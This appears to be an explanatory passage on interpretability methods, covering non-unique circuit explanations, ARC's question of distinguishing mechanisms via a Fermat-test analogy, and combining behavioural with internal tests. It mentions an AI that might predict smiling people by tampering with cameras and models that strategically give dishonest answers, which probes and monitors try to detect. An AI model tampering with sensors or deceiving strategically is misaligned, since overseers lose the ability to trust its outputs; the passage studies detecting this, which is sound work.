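The median number of perfectly matching explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of matching explanations.

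XOR is an extreme case because its two inputs have only four clean combinations, which leaves few different predictions to test. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest networks. Nobody can list all the explanations for a large language model.

They also consider the reply that a unique explanation is unnecessary if every surviving one lets us predict and control the network equally well. That is reasonable for claims about labels and for some claims about grounds. For example, if every surviving mechanism checks for whole words, the evaluator can say that the network does so without knowing which units are involved. The ambiguity matters if some surviving mechanisms check for words and others for letters.

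### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart quickly

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center, raises a different difficulty. A model may give the same output through either of two mechanisms, depending on the input, and there may be no efficient way to tell which one produced it. For example, an AI that predicts what cameras will show might predict smiling people because they will be happy or because somebody will tamper with the cameras.

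The post's closest mathematical example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, pick a smaller number a and check whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest, 561 (3 × 11 × 17), passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each 1 less than a prime factor of 561, rather than because it is prime.

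Intermediate steps can reveal the difference. With a = 2, dividing 2^280 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could give a remainder of 1 when squared, but 67 does too, so 561 is not prime. The Rabin–Miller test uses this fact. However, someone who knew only the Fermat test would have no obvious way to know which steps to inspect, and mathematicians lacked such a test for many years.

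ARC had found no clear case of two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can separate. The post still gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially when "distinct mechanism" has no exact definition.

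### When the two kinds of evidence work together

Internal and behavioural tests can each eliminate candidates that the other can't. Consider four programs for the 'lizard' task:

| Program | Says no to 'lizards' | Has a separate result for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Compares each word with 'lizard' | yes | yes |
| Looks up the string in a list based on whole words | yes | no |
| Searches each word for the letters | no | yes |
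| Looks up the string in a list based on letters | no | no |

A behavioural test with plurals rules out the bottom two programs. Interchange interventions on strings without plurals rule out the two look-up programs, which have no separate results to copy. Only the first program passes both tests.

The CEM in the bird audit is a real example. Its species predictions looked good, and its concept scores matched the species labels 95% of the time. The auditors found the problem by changing the picture and observing the predictions and concept scores together.

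Combining the two adds little if both miss the same cases. For example, a probe trained and tested only on strings without plurals can't show whether a classifier uses the word rule or the letter rule. Interventions also depend on choosing the right units. Khanzadeh and colleagues got false certificates because their networks bypassed the unit they were assumed to use in every candidate.

The benefit of reading a model's activations varies by task. *Telling FIBS* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons of probes with monitors that see only a model's text. Probes did at least as well as the text monitors at detecting models that strategically gave dishonest answers to unsafe requests, but methods that read activations did not improve the performance of an automated agent that audits models.
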